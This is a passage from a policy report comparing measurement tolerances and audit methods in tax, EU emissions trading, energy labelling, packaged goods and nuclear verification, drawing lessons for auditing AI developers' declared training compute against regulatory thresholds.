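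The most important safe harbour for comparison uses the simplified effective tax rate, which is simplified taxes divided by simplified income. According to OECD Pillars, a website on these rules, if this rate is at least 15% in a country, the top-up tax there counts as zero. A company with simplified income of €200 million and simplified taxes of €31 million has a rate of 15.5% and can skip the full calculation. With taxes of €29 million, its rate is 14.5%, so it must look for another safe harbour or do the full calculation. The top-up would be about €1 million if the full figures matched the simplified ones, but the full calculation could also give a rate above 15%.

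Simplified calculations can still be complicated. The chapter on this safe harbour in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) is almost 60 pages long. A cruder, temporary safe harbour relies on reports that multinationals already file for each country. It was due to expire, but the package extended it to tax years ending as late as June 2029, according to JD Supra's *What a relief*.

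#### A safe harbour for compute

A compute regulator could turn the upper limit that auditors can calculate from cloud bills into a very short safe harbour. It would clear any developer whose total chip-hours, at the chip's highest peak speed, came to less than 10^25 FLOP. For NVIDIA's H100, at its 8-bit peak speed, the limit would be

10^25 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 million chip-hours

A developer below this limit would not have to estimate its utilisation. The test would cover only fairly small projects, since 1.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format correspond to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. A developer with a larger project would make an ordinary estimate. A developer could cheat mainly by leaving out some of its chips, so the regulator would need a count from someone other than the developer.

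The regulator could extend the safe harbour by fixing a standard utilisation, much as India fixes a standard margin. With a standard of 60%, a developer that achieved 40% would declare 1.5 times its true total. It might accept this to save paperwork if its true total was far below the threshold or already above it. But a developer that achieved 65% would declare 8% too little, which is the same problem as in the OECD's example of the efficient company. The standard therefore has to be higher than any utilisation developers can achieve, and the regulator has to update it as chips and software improve. India sets its margins for three years at a time, which would be a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

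### Penalties that start above a certain error

The US tax authority can correct an understatement of any size, but under section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code it charges a penalty for a substantial understatement only if the error exceeds both a set percentage and a set amount of money. A small error can still lead to a penalty if it results from negligence.

Suppose the penalty is 20% of the missing tax and applies once a tenth of the correct tax is missing. A company that owes $1,000,000 and declares $920,000 pays only the missing $80,000. If it declares $880,000, it pays the missing $120,000 plus a $24,000 penalty. The table compares this approach with India's two bands for a declared value of 100, assuming for simplicity that the penalty starts when the recalculated value is more than 10% above the declared value.

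| Recalculated value | Taxed value, 3% band | Taxed value, 110% property rule | Taxed value, penalty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| 105 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111, plus a penalty |

For compute, a penalty threshold would avoid the worst effect of a deemed-compliance band, because the tolerance would affect only the sanction and a developer's duties would still depend on the true total. A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used 1.1 × 10^25 would take on the duties of the higher category, but would not be fined for the 22% error.

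A penalty-free zone does have a weakness, which a formula from the economics of tax evasion makes clear. If the authority detects evasion with probability δ and charges a fine of θ times the evaded tax in addition to the tax itself, the average return on each euro of tax evaded is

r = 1 − δ · (1 + θ)

With a fine of 50% and a 10% chance of detection, r is 0.85, so evading a euro of tax gains 85 cents on average. Evasion loses money on average only when the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. Without a fine, θ is zero and r is 1 − δ, which is positive unless detection is certain. A taxpayer who deliberately understates tax within a penalty-free zone can therefore only gain financially, and the same is true of a developer that understates its compute by a few per cent. The US keeps its penalty for negligence however small the understatement. A compute regulator could similarly withdraw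 the penalty-free zone whenever a developer's own records show that it knew the true figure was higher.

The tax analogy also fails when it comes to correcting declared values. A tax inspector can often determine the right amount from invoices and bank statements, but an auditor of training compute usually has only another estimate, which may be worse than the developer's. If a regulator substituted the audited value whenever the two differed, it would replace many good figures with bad ones. It should correct a declared value only after a review has produced better evidence than either side had at the start.

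Late compliance is also a better remedy in tax than in AI. A company that pays its missing tax two years late, with interest, leaves the state roughly as well off as if the company had paid on time. A developer that should have tested a model for systemic risks before release can run the tests two years later, but people will have used the model in the meantime.

### Automatic queries

Spain's tax authority looks for discrepancies without choosing a tolerance for each taxpayer. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) describes a computer system that checks every tax return for inconsistencies and then compares it with the company's financial statements and with information from banks and trading partners. If something does not match, auditors examine the available records and send a letter asking for an explanation or more tax. They may start a full audit if the discrepancy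 is large.

Much of the information comes from Modelo 347, a form on which companies list the value of their transactions with every supplier and client. Suppose a manufacturer reports sales of €1.0 million to a wholesaler that reports purchases of €1.2 million. The system can find the missing €200,000 without estimating what the manufacturer should have earned. India's goods and services tax has a similar procedure. If the tax on a business's listed sales exceeds the tax in its summary return by more than a set margin, the business receives a notice and must pay the difference or explain it.

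These comparisons work because the two companies have opposite interests. The manufacturer saves tax by hiding a sale, while the wholesaler loses a deduction if it doesn't report the purchase. Shoppers have no such reason to keep receipts, so sales to the public are much harder to check. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite research suggesting that in Italy and Denmark people may fail to declare more than 40% of the income that nobody else reports to the tax authority.

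A regulator could run a similar check on compute with the chip-hours from a cloud provider. Dividing the declared value by the chip-hours and the peak speed gives the utilisation that the declaration implies:

implied utilisation = declared value / (chip-seconds · peak speed)

For Llama 3.1 405B, a declared value of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million H100 hours imply a utilisation of 35%. The usual range for language models is 20% to 60%, so the regulator's software could send a query whenever the result was outside it. If Meta had declared half as much compute, the implied utilisation would have been 17%, which would have triggered a query. If it had divided the original figure by 1.5, the result would have been 23%, which would have passed. The check takes little effort, but it would mostly catch large understatements, and it would also flag honest developers whose chips had spent a lot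 of time on other work.

Compute regulators have far fewer independent records than tax authorities. A cloud company has a good reason to bill for every chip-hour, but no stake in how the customer used it. A developer with its own data centre may have no trading partner that records its usage. If the chip-hours, the energy figure and the declared compute all come from the developer, comparing them catches little besides careless errors, because a dishonest developer can make all three agree.

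### Clustering below a threshold

Some companies adjust their declarations to stay below the threshold for stricter supervision. The best evidence of this also comes from Spain, where Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that companies cluster just below the revenue at which a special tax unit takes over. The 2015 working paper gives detailed estimates.

The Spanish tax authority set up its Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995 to supervise companies with revenue above about €6 million (originally a billion pesetas). The threshold makes a good natural experiment because tax rates, reporting requirements and automatic checks are the same on both sides of it. The difference is that the unit has more auditors per company, and they are better qualified and more experienced. A company that reports €5.9 million instead of €6.1 million therefore gains mainly by avoiding closer attention.

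Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used 285,570 annual reports from companies with revenue between €3 million and €9 million, covering 1995 to 2007. They sorted the companies into 100 revenue bands of about €60,000 each, then fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the €6 million threshold to estimate how many companies each band would have contained if the unit had not existed. The bands just below the threshold contained clearly more companies than the curve predicted, and those just above it contained fewer.

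Companies that would otherwise have been a little above the threshold reported €94,000 less revenue on average, or about 1.6%. This average includes many companies that did not react. Those that did reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. To get the lower figure, the researchers used the companies still reporting just over €6 million to estimate how many found it too difficult to adjust. Their formula implies that about two-thirds did. The upper figure is the distance from the threshold to €6.53 million, where the actual numbers meet the curve again.

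Companies can stay below a threshold by selling less or by reporting less. To tell the two apart, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what companies spent on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue. If companies below the threshold had really limited their sales, both shares should have been higher just above it. The wage share was higher there, but the materials share dropped sharply. This fits companies that hide some sales, overstate purchases and pay some wages off the books. The researchers do not claim that these ratios prove cause and effect, but they conclude that a genuine reduction in sales cannot be the whole explanation. There is also anecdotal evidence that some owners split their companies in two.

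The clustering was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, and weaker among shops, restaurants and hotels. Better records therefore made companies more eager to avoid auditors who could check them. Companies above the threshold also reported higher taxable profits, about 6% of revenue compared with 5% below it, which suggests that the closer monitoring worked.

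Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez find it remarkable that companies did not cluster below another revenue threshold, under which they paid a corporate tax rate of 30% instead of 35%. They take this as a sign that companies fear close monitoring more than higher taxes. Their online appendix (2017) weakens the comparison. The lower rate applied only to the first €90,121 of profit (€120,202 from 2005), so it could save a company no more than about €4,500 a year, or €6,000 from 2005. A smaller cluster did appear at €4.75 million in revenue, one of the criteria for a compulsory external audit that cost €10,000 to €30,000 a year.

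AI developers near 10^25 FLOP have at least as much reason as the Spanish companies to stay below the threshold, because crossing it adds legal duties as well as attention. They also have more room to do so. The companies that reacted changed their reported revenue by less than 10%, and a developer can often change its compute estimate by that much just by choosing a different method.

There are far too few large models for regulators to repeat the Spanish analysis, but they could still make a rough count. Suppose 15 models have declared values within a factor of 1.3 of the threshold, from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If developers paid no attention to the threshold and models were spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of 12 or more falling below it would be less than 2%. Smaller models are probably more common, so regulators should expect somewhat more than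 half to be below.

Even a clear cluster would not show that anyone had lied, because a developer is free to stop training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a lawmaker may be content if some do. The Spanish method for separating real from reported reductions could help. If developers just below the threshold had really trained less, the utilisation implied by their declarations should be similar to everyone else's. Unusually low utilisation would suggest under-reporting, as long as the chip-hours came from a cloud provider or another source that the developer did not control.

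## Tolerances for emissions, product labels and packaged goods

Factories in the European Union declare tonnes of carbon dioxide, appliance makers declare kilowatt-hours and food packers declare grams. Each company measures first, and an outsider may measure again with a different instrument. This resembles a compute audit more than a disputed price does, because both sides are measuring the same physical quantity. EU law treats the three cases differently, especially in whether the company itself may use the tolerance.

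### Emissions trading

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations, steelworks and other large emitters hand over one allowance, a tradable permit, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. An operator usually calculates its emissions from the amount of fuel it burns and the fuel's energy and carbon content. An accredited verifier, independent of the operator and the authorities, then checks the annual report.

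The EU's emissions rules treat measurement uncertainty separately from mistakes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) defines tiers, each with a maximum permissible uncertainty over the reporting period. Larger installations generally have to meet the highest tier. If an operator cannot reach even the lowest tier for part of its plant, or could do so only at unreasonable cost, it may use its own method for that part. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, then requires the operator to show that uncertainty for the whole installation is at most 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%, depending on the installation's size. The operator must also recalculate this uncertainty every year by a recognised standard and report the result. The EU allows a 30% margin for compute declarations but does not prescribe how to calculate whether an estimate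 meets it.

A separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), covers misstatements, which it defines as omissions, misrepresentations or errors in the reported data, excluding the permitted measurement uncertainty. The verifier compares misstatements with a materiality level, the size at which errors become serious (the term is also used in company accounts). The level is 5% of total reported emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger ones.

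Suppose an installation reports 400,000 tonnes and the verifier finds that it left out a fuel delivery that released 3,000 tonnes. The error is 0.75% of the total, far below the materiality level of 20,000 tonnes, but the operator still has to correct it. Operators have to correct every misstatement that the verifier communicates to them.

The materiality level matters if the operator leaves errors uncorrected. The verifier then asks the operator what caused them and adds them together. Three omissions of 8,000 tonnes each would total 6%, which is above the 5% level, so the verifier could not approve the report. The verifier may also treat a total below 5% as material if the nature of the errors and the circumstances justify it. If the remaining errors are not material, the authority assesses them, decides which ones the operator must correct, and substitutes a conservative estimate where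 appropriate. An operator therefore has no right to keep a known 3% error in its favour.

#### Why larger emitters get a smaller percentage

The same percentage tolerance is worth more money at a larger plant. The table prices emissions at €80 a tonne, the reference price EUR-Lex gives for judging whether better measurement justifies its cost.

| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Materiality level | Level in tonnes | Value at €80 a tonne |
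|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | €200,000 |
| 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 | €2 million |
| 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 | €960,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 2% | 100,000 | €8 million |

The smaller percentage only partly offsets size, since the largest plant in the table still has the largest level in tonnes. It also means that the level drops from 25,000 tonnes to 10,000 once emissions pass 500,000 tonnes.

Better measurement is also worth more at a large plant. An operator that wants to use a lower tier because of the cost has to compare that cost with a benefit, which for fuel measurements is

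benefit = (current uncertainty − required uncertainty) · annual emissions · €80

Cutting the uncertainty from 5% to 2.5% has a benefit of €80,000 a year for a fuel source that emits 40,000 tonnes a year, and €2 million a year for one that emits a million tonnes. If the better meter costs €300,000 a year, including depreciation, only the operator of the smaller source can decline to install it.

An installation's size category depends on its average verified emissions in the previous trading period, which lasts several years. An operator therefore cannot qualify for the looser percentage by reporting lower emissions this year.

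#### Small sources and second meters

Operators may use conservative estimates for minor fuels or materials that together account for less than 1,000 tonnes of emissions a year, or less than 2% of the total up to a maximum of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. A compute regulator could similarly let developers enter a deliberately high estimate for small training stages, such as a short fine-tuning stage. The emissions limit is much lower than the 20% that Erben and colleagues suggest for techniques that developers need not track in detail.

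Operators also have to use a supplier's meter instead of their own if the supplier's measures at least as well, gives more reliable results and is less open to error or manipulation within the company. They can use the supplier's invoices if the two companies are independent. Under a similar rule for compute, a developer that rents its chips would take the chip-hours from its cloud bill.

Comparing declared and audited values closely resembles the case where one installation pipes carbon dioxide to another and both measure the flow. The verifier checks whether the uncertainty of the two measuring systems can explain any difference. If it can, both installations report the arithmetic average of their measurements. If not, the verifier checks that any adjustment was conservative and that the authority approved it.

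Say the sender measures 100,000 tonnes and the receiver 103,000, and each meter has an uncertainty of 2.5%. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is about 3.5% (√(2.5² + 2.5²)), so a 3% difference is within the expected range and both report the average, 101,500 tonnes. If the receiver had measured 110,000, meter uncertainty could not explain the difference. The acceptable difference depends on the uncertainty of the two meters, as in the earlier calculation of a review trigger, and the European Commission has not set a separate percentage for it.

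When a verifier finds errors in a sample, the operator must explain their main causes. The verifier then decides whether to enlarge the sample and which part of the data the operator must correct. Similarly, a compute auditor who found one training stage missing from the records could look for other missing stages before calculating the gap between declared and audited compute.

### Energy labels

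Manufacturers of dishwashers, televisions and other appliances usually test their own products. They put the results in technical documentation and, for many products, on a label with a class such as A or D. National authorities then make spot checks. Because test equipment differs between laboratories, the law sets a tolerance of up to 19% for each measured quantity.

The authority first tests one unit. If the result is outside the tolerance, the authority tests three more, and their average has to be within the tolerance. Under the European Commission's *Amendments to Annex V to Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1059/2010*, which concern dishwashers, if a model fails the second test, all the models that the supplier has listed as equivalent fail too.

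For example, a machine might have a declared consumption of 200 kilowatt-hours a year and a tolerance of 10%, which allows a measured value of up to 220. The first unit uses 226, so the authority tests three more and measures 212, 219 and 221. The three average about 217, so the model passes, although two of the four units were above 220. The second test protects honest manufacturers from failing because of a single bad unit or reading.

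A training run happens only once, so an auditor cannot test three more units. The nearest equivalent would be to audit the same run again with a method that does not share the first method's bias.

#### How manufacturers used up the tolerance

Some manufacturers treated the inspector's tolerance as an allowance for themselves. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2016), a draft, describes three ways of doing this:

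- A product's measured value puts it in class B, but a value 7% lower would put it in class A. The manufacturer declares the lower value, knowing that the inspector's tolerance is 15%.
- The declared value misses a legal minimum by 7%. The manufacturer sells the product anyway, because the shortfall is within 15%.
- The technical documentation contains the true consumption, but the label shows 5% less, which is within a tolerance of 10%.

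In the first case, the Commission saw little chance that a single inspection would catch the manufacturer, though repeated inspections might. A rough calculation suggests that repetition would help very little. Suppose the true consumption is 100, the manufacturer declares 93, and independent tests vary with a standard deviation of 5%. The inspector accepts results up to about 107. The first unit has an 8% chance of exceeding that, and the average of three more units has less than a 1% chance. The model would fail both tests about once in 1,500 inspections, so 100 inspections would have only a 6% chance of catching it.

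The evidence for widespread abuse comes from one industry, European lighting. Consultations showed that using the tolerance in this way was the "general rule" among manufacturers, and even the harmonised standards described the practice. When the Commission clarified the labelling rules for lamps, manufacturers had to move most of their halogen lamps from class C to class D. In other industries, the Commission's investigation found only anecdotal and inconclusive evidence.

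The Commission also had no statistics on the energy savings lost. It calculated that if misuse reduced the savings in one average product group by 5%, the loss would be about 1.5 terawatt-hours, although its own average of 35 terawatt-hours per group gives 1.75. The 5% is an assumption, so the result illustrates the possible size of the loss.

#### The ban, and the exception for lamps

The European Commission first presented a correction to experts and industry in November 2012 and adopted it four years later. Its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016), which covers minimum efficiency requirements, allows only authorities to use the tolerances, and only to verify compliance. Manufacturers may not use them to set the values in their documentation or to interpret those values in their own favour. Published values may not be more favourable than the documented ones.

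The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/254* (2017) applies the same ban to energy labels without changing the tolerances. Under the Commission's proposal, an inspector who detected this kind of misuse had to declare the product non-compliant on that ground alone. An inspector can therefore act on a mismatch between two documents, even when the product would have passed a laboratory test.

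The Commission left the minimum requirements for lamps out of the 2016 regulation. Industry data showed that a strict reading would have removed many lamp types from the market, including halogen bulbs that lawmakers had wanted to keep on sale as replacements for the banned incandescent ones. After years of use, the tolerance had in effect become part of the minimum requirements, so removing it would have made them stricter. The Commission postponed the clarification until it could review the requirements themselves.

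Even after the ban, manufacturers and authorities could still be unsure which values belonged in the documentation and how the tolerances applied to them, so the European Commission (2021) added a definition of "declared values" to six newer labelling regulations.

DIGITALEUROPE (2016), a trade association for technology companies, supported the ban but objected to a change of wording that tied the tolerance to the declared value instead of the legal limit, because it feared that authorities would fail products that were within the limit. For example, a device might have a limit of 1 watt, a declared value of 0.5 watts and a tolerance of 10%. If the inspector measures 0.6 watts, the result is 20% above the declared value, which exceeds the tolerance, but it is still well below the limit.

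The same thing can happen with compute, when a declared value is badly wrong but the audited value is still below the threshold. The regulator can reasonably require a correction without treating the model as having crossed the threshold. Separate findings on whether the declaration was accurate and whether the model crossed the threshold would help, and would also answer much of DIGITALEUROPE's objection.

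### Packaged goods

Packing machines never put exactly the same amount into every pack. *Council Directive 76/211/EEC* (1976), still in force with amendments and available on EUR-Lex, sets the EU's rules for goods sold in fixed amounts from 5 grams to 10 kilograms or from 5 millilitres to 10 litres. Packs that meet the rules may carry a small "e", and no EU country may refuse them because of how much they contain or how the packer measured it.

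A batch has to meet three conditions. The average contents must not be less than the amount on the label. Only a small proportion of packs may fall short by more than a tolerable error, and no pack that falls short by more than twice that error may carry the "e". The tolerable error depends on the size of the pack:

| Amount on the label | Tolerable error |
|---|---|
| 5 to 50 g | 9% |
| 50 to 100 g | 4.5 g |
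| 100 to 200 g | 4.5% |
| 200 to 300 g | 9 g |
| 300 to 500 g | 3% |
| 500 to 1,000 g | 15 g |
| 1 to 10 kg | 1.5% |

Alternating between percentages and fixed amounts prevents sudden jumps in the allowed error. At 50 grams, 9% is 4.5 grams, and the allowed error stays at 4.5 grams until the pack reaches 100 grams, where it equals 4.5%. The allowed error in grams never falls as packs get bigger, unlike the materiality level for emissions.

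#### A 500-gram pack

For a 500-gram pack of coffee, the tolerable error is 15 grams. Packs below 485 grams count as defective, and those below 470 grams may not carry the "e". An inspector who weighs packs from a batch of 2,000 without opening them starts with a random sample of 50:

- With two or fewer defective packs, the batch passes this check.
- With five or more, it fails.
- With three or four, the inspector weighs another 50, and the batch passes if the total is six or fewer.

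If the inspector has to open the packs, the sample is only 20, and two defective packs fail the batch. EUR-Lex describes this destructive testing as less effective than non-destructive testing and restricts it to cases where the latter is impracticable.

The inspector also checks the average. Because a sample can be slightly light by chance, the lowest acceptable average is a little below the label:

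lowest average = Q − t · s / √n

Q is the amount on the label, s is the standard deviation of the contents, n is the number of packs in the sample, and t is a statistical multiplier for 99.5% confidence, which is 2.68 for 50 packs. If the contents vary by 6 grams, the limit is

500 − 2.68 × 6 / √50 ≈ 497.7 g

A batch that really averages 500 grams would fail this check about once in 200 inspections.

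The two checks detect different kinds of underfilling. A packer with a precise machine, whose packs vary by only 3 grams, might aim for 490 grams and save 10 grams on every pack. Fewer than 5% of the packs would be below 485 grams, and the batch would have about an 80% chance of passing the first check. But it would almost certainly fail the second, which requires an average of at least 498.9 grams. A careless packer might instead fill a tenth of the packs with 460 grams and the rest with 505. The average would be 500.5 grams, but about five packs in a sample of 50 would be defective.

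The inspector's measurement error may be at most a fifth of the tolerable error, or 3 grams for this pack. At the same ratio, a 30% compute tolerance would require an auditor to be accurate to within 6%, and few outside methods have come close to that in tests. Until auditors can do better, a compute tolerance has to leave much more room for measurement error than a packaging tolerance does.

### Applying the rules to compute

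Appliance makers may not rely on the inspector's tolerance at all, and packers may use theirs only for natural variation between packs, not to lower the average. The 30% margin for compute is looser because the developer may rely on it. Suppose a developer calculates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9.5 × 10^24. The calculated total is less than 30% above the declared value, so on a literal reading of the guidelines the declaration may be acceptable, although the developer believes its model is above the threshold.

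A ban like the one for energy labels would close this gap. Developers would have to declare their best estimate, without rounding it in their favour, and only the auditor could apply a tolerance. An inspector could then prove a breach by comparing the declaration with the developer's worksheets, which is far easier than measuring compute from outside. The lighting case suggests writing this rule early, because if developers became used to declaring such models below the threshold, a later correction would suddenly put those models above it.

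Emissions law offers the best rule for small errors, which is to correct any identified mistake, even one within the tolerance. If an auditor finds that a developer left out a fine-tuning stage worth 1% of the total, the developer should add it. That correction would put a developer that declared 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. An unexplained 15% difference between two methods should not by itself lead to a correction, because no mistake has been identified.

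The reason for giving large emitters a smaller percentage tolerance mostly does not apply to compute. An emitter must surrender an allowance for every extra tonne of carbon dioxide, but a developer's duties increase only at a threshold, so the tolerance need not shrink as models get larger. The exception is accounting for all the chip time in a data centre. A fixed percentage would leave more compute unexplained in a larger data centre, so the percentage should shrink with size.

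A regulator could also adapt the packers' three conditions for a developer with several models. Doubling a tolerance of 1.42 on the logarithmic scale gives about 2. After the auditor corrected for known bias, the developer's gaps would have to average no more than 1, allowing for chance variation. Few could exceed 1.42, and any gap above 2 would trigger a full investigation. The condition on the average is the hardest to adapt because few developers train enough large models, so in practice the regulator would have to rely mainly on the limits for single models.

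## Tolerances in nuclear safeguards and the nuclear test limit

Arms-control inspectors are usually less trusting than tax officers and product inspectors, who can assume that most of the declarations they check are honest. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), each country tends to assume that the others would cheat if they were confident of not being caught. Two nuclear regimes have had to set tolerances on that basis, one accounting for plutonium and uranium in civilian plants and the other limiting the size of underground weapons tests.

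### Accounting for plutonium

A plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel keeps an account of it, much as a shop keeps an account of its stock. At the end of each period the operator measures what is left and compares it with what the records say should be there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (B + R − S) − E

B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped or discarded as measured waste, and E is the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 580 kg, the MUF is 20 kg.

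That need not mean theft. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks, and all four figures are measurements. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF is

σ = √(σ_B² + σ_R² + σ_S² + σ_E²)

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects these accounts, compares losses with a fixed amount called a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The amount is the same for a small laboratory and a very large plant.

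Suppose the standard error at this plant is 1% of the 8 tonnes that pass through it each year, or 80 kg (ten significant quantities). The missing 20 kg would be only a quarter of a standard error, although it is more than enough for two bombs. If the inspector accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 131 kg, and a theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. To detect that theft 95% of the time, the standard error would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's throughput.

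Inspectors can get closer to this goal by having the operator close the account more often. With monthly balances, about 667 kg passes through each month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. If the thief takes all 8 kg in one month, the chance of detection rises to about 33%. (This ignores the error in measuring the stock, which does not shrink with the period.) But if the thief takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month, the chance of at least one alarm during the year is 53%, compared with 46% for an honest operator.

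For this reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. If the seal on a storage vault is intact, nobody has opened the vault since the last count, and the inspector can reuse the earlier figure without adding a new measurement error. Cameras show whether containers left by an undeclared route. If the evidence is still ambiguous, the IAEA commonly has the plant's whole inventory established again, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and expensive.

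### A cap on unexplained compute

Percentage tolerances have the same weakness for compute. A regulator that accepts a 30% gap on a declaration of 5 × 10^26 FLOP leaves 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained, which is more than a whole training run at the usual American threshold.

| Declared total (FLOP) | 30% of it (FLOP) | Runs at 10^25 that would fit | Runs at 10^26 that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
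| 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 | 1.5 |

A regulator could therefore add an absolute cap, the equivalent of a significant quantity:

permitted unexplained compute = the smaller of 0.3 · D and K

D is the declared total and K is a fixed number of operations. The natural choice for K is the compute of a model that the law covers. The cap would replace the percentage for declared totals above 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if K is 10^25 FLOP, and above 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP if K is 10^26 FLOP.

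The cap is useful for an account of everything that a data centre or a company computed, but much less useful for the declared value of a single model. If a model declared at 5 × 10^26 operations really took 6.5 × 10^26, its developer has made a large error but is already subject to every duty. The missing operations are alarming only if they went into a different model, and an auditor who recounts one model from its parameters and training tokens could not detect that.

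The main objection is that nobody can measure compute accurately enough to enforce such a cap. If the auditor's error is 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, as in the earlier examples, a cap of 10^25 would flag about 45% of honest operators whose data centres performed 5 × 10^26, and even a cap of 10^26 would flag 11%. The lower cap would achieve a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection only if the auditor's error were about 0.6%. The best estimate from power readings, made on two chips in a laboratory, had a median error of about 10%.

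Monthly accounts would help here too. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP is 2% of a year's work at this data centre, but 24% of a month's. If the operator did all the hidden work in a single month, an auditor with an error of 0.15 would detect it about 42% of the time in a monthly account, compared with about 6% in a yearly one.

Compute audits could also have an equivalent of seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a job's power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. The auditor could learn that pattern by running the declared job on similar chips. If an hour's pattern matches, the auditor can attribute that hour to the declared job without estimating how many operations the chips performed. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to run a job in fewer hours while imitating its normal pattern, and nobody has yet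 tested how hard that would be.

Another way to avoid the objection is to limit how much computing power a country or company may own. Inspectors would have to count chips and look for hidden ones, but they would not need to know how the chips were used or estimate their utilisation. However, the limit would also restrict harmless work.

Nuclear inspectors kept the 8 kg goal as a measure of what matters, even though their measurements were not precise enough to meet it, and collected other evidence to make up the difference. An absolute cap on unexplained compute would be most useful in the same role. An operator with more than K of unexplained compute would have to accept closer monitoring, which is easier to justify than a penalty when 45% of honest operators would exceed the cap.

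### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer parallel to a compute threshold, because it set a single number and each side had to estimate whether the other had exceeded it. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974. It limits underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

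Measurement had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Experts thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could easily monitor all three levels. Van der Vink and Paine believe that 150 was chosen mainly because it would hardly affect the American weapons programme.

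The two countries did agree on one tolerance. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a later report from the Office of Technology Assessment, explains that they allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year because weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The statement recording this understanding, which went to the US Senate with the treaty, gives no figure for "slight". It does not treat such breaches as violations, but it calls them a cause for concern and lets either side ask for consultations.

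This allowance, often nicknamed the "whoops" clause, covered bombs that actually exceeded 150 kilotons, not errors in the other side's measurements. The closest equivalent in compute is a training run that turns out larger than the developer forecast. Such an overrun would be much harder to excuse under an AI treaty, because a developer can watch the total grow for weeks and stop before it reaches the limit, while a bomb designer learns the yield only after the explosion.

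#### What a factor of 2 meant

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. American experts described their method as accurate to within a factor of 2. In seismology this meant that, for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would be between 75 and 300. About half would be between 118 and 190. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is

ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.35

This is more than twice the 0.15 in the compute examples, which a seismologist would call a factor of about 1.34.

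Critics saw the uncertainty as room to cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports the sceptics' argument that an uncertainty of a factor of 2 made the treaty basically unverifiable. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300.

Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and an equal chance of measuring more than 600. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both have measured within the limit only about once in 1,600 attempts. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor of 2 because they expected to notice a sustained programme of large tests, and thought that a single undetected test would have little military value.

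The argument works only if the error is random. If the method always underestimates tests at a certain site, a cheat can use that site every time. A developer could likewise exploit a compute auditor who always assumes the same utilisation.

### The correction that was too small

The American estimates did have a constant bias, but it made Soviet tests look larger than they were. Seismologists calculated yields with a formula of the form

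M = A + B · log q + bias correction

M is the measured strength of the seismic waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. The rock under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size sends out much stronger waves. The US had seen how large the effect could be in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island where the rock absorbs less. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield.

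When the limit took effect in 1976, US Air Force analysts began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The following year, their scientific advisers agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

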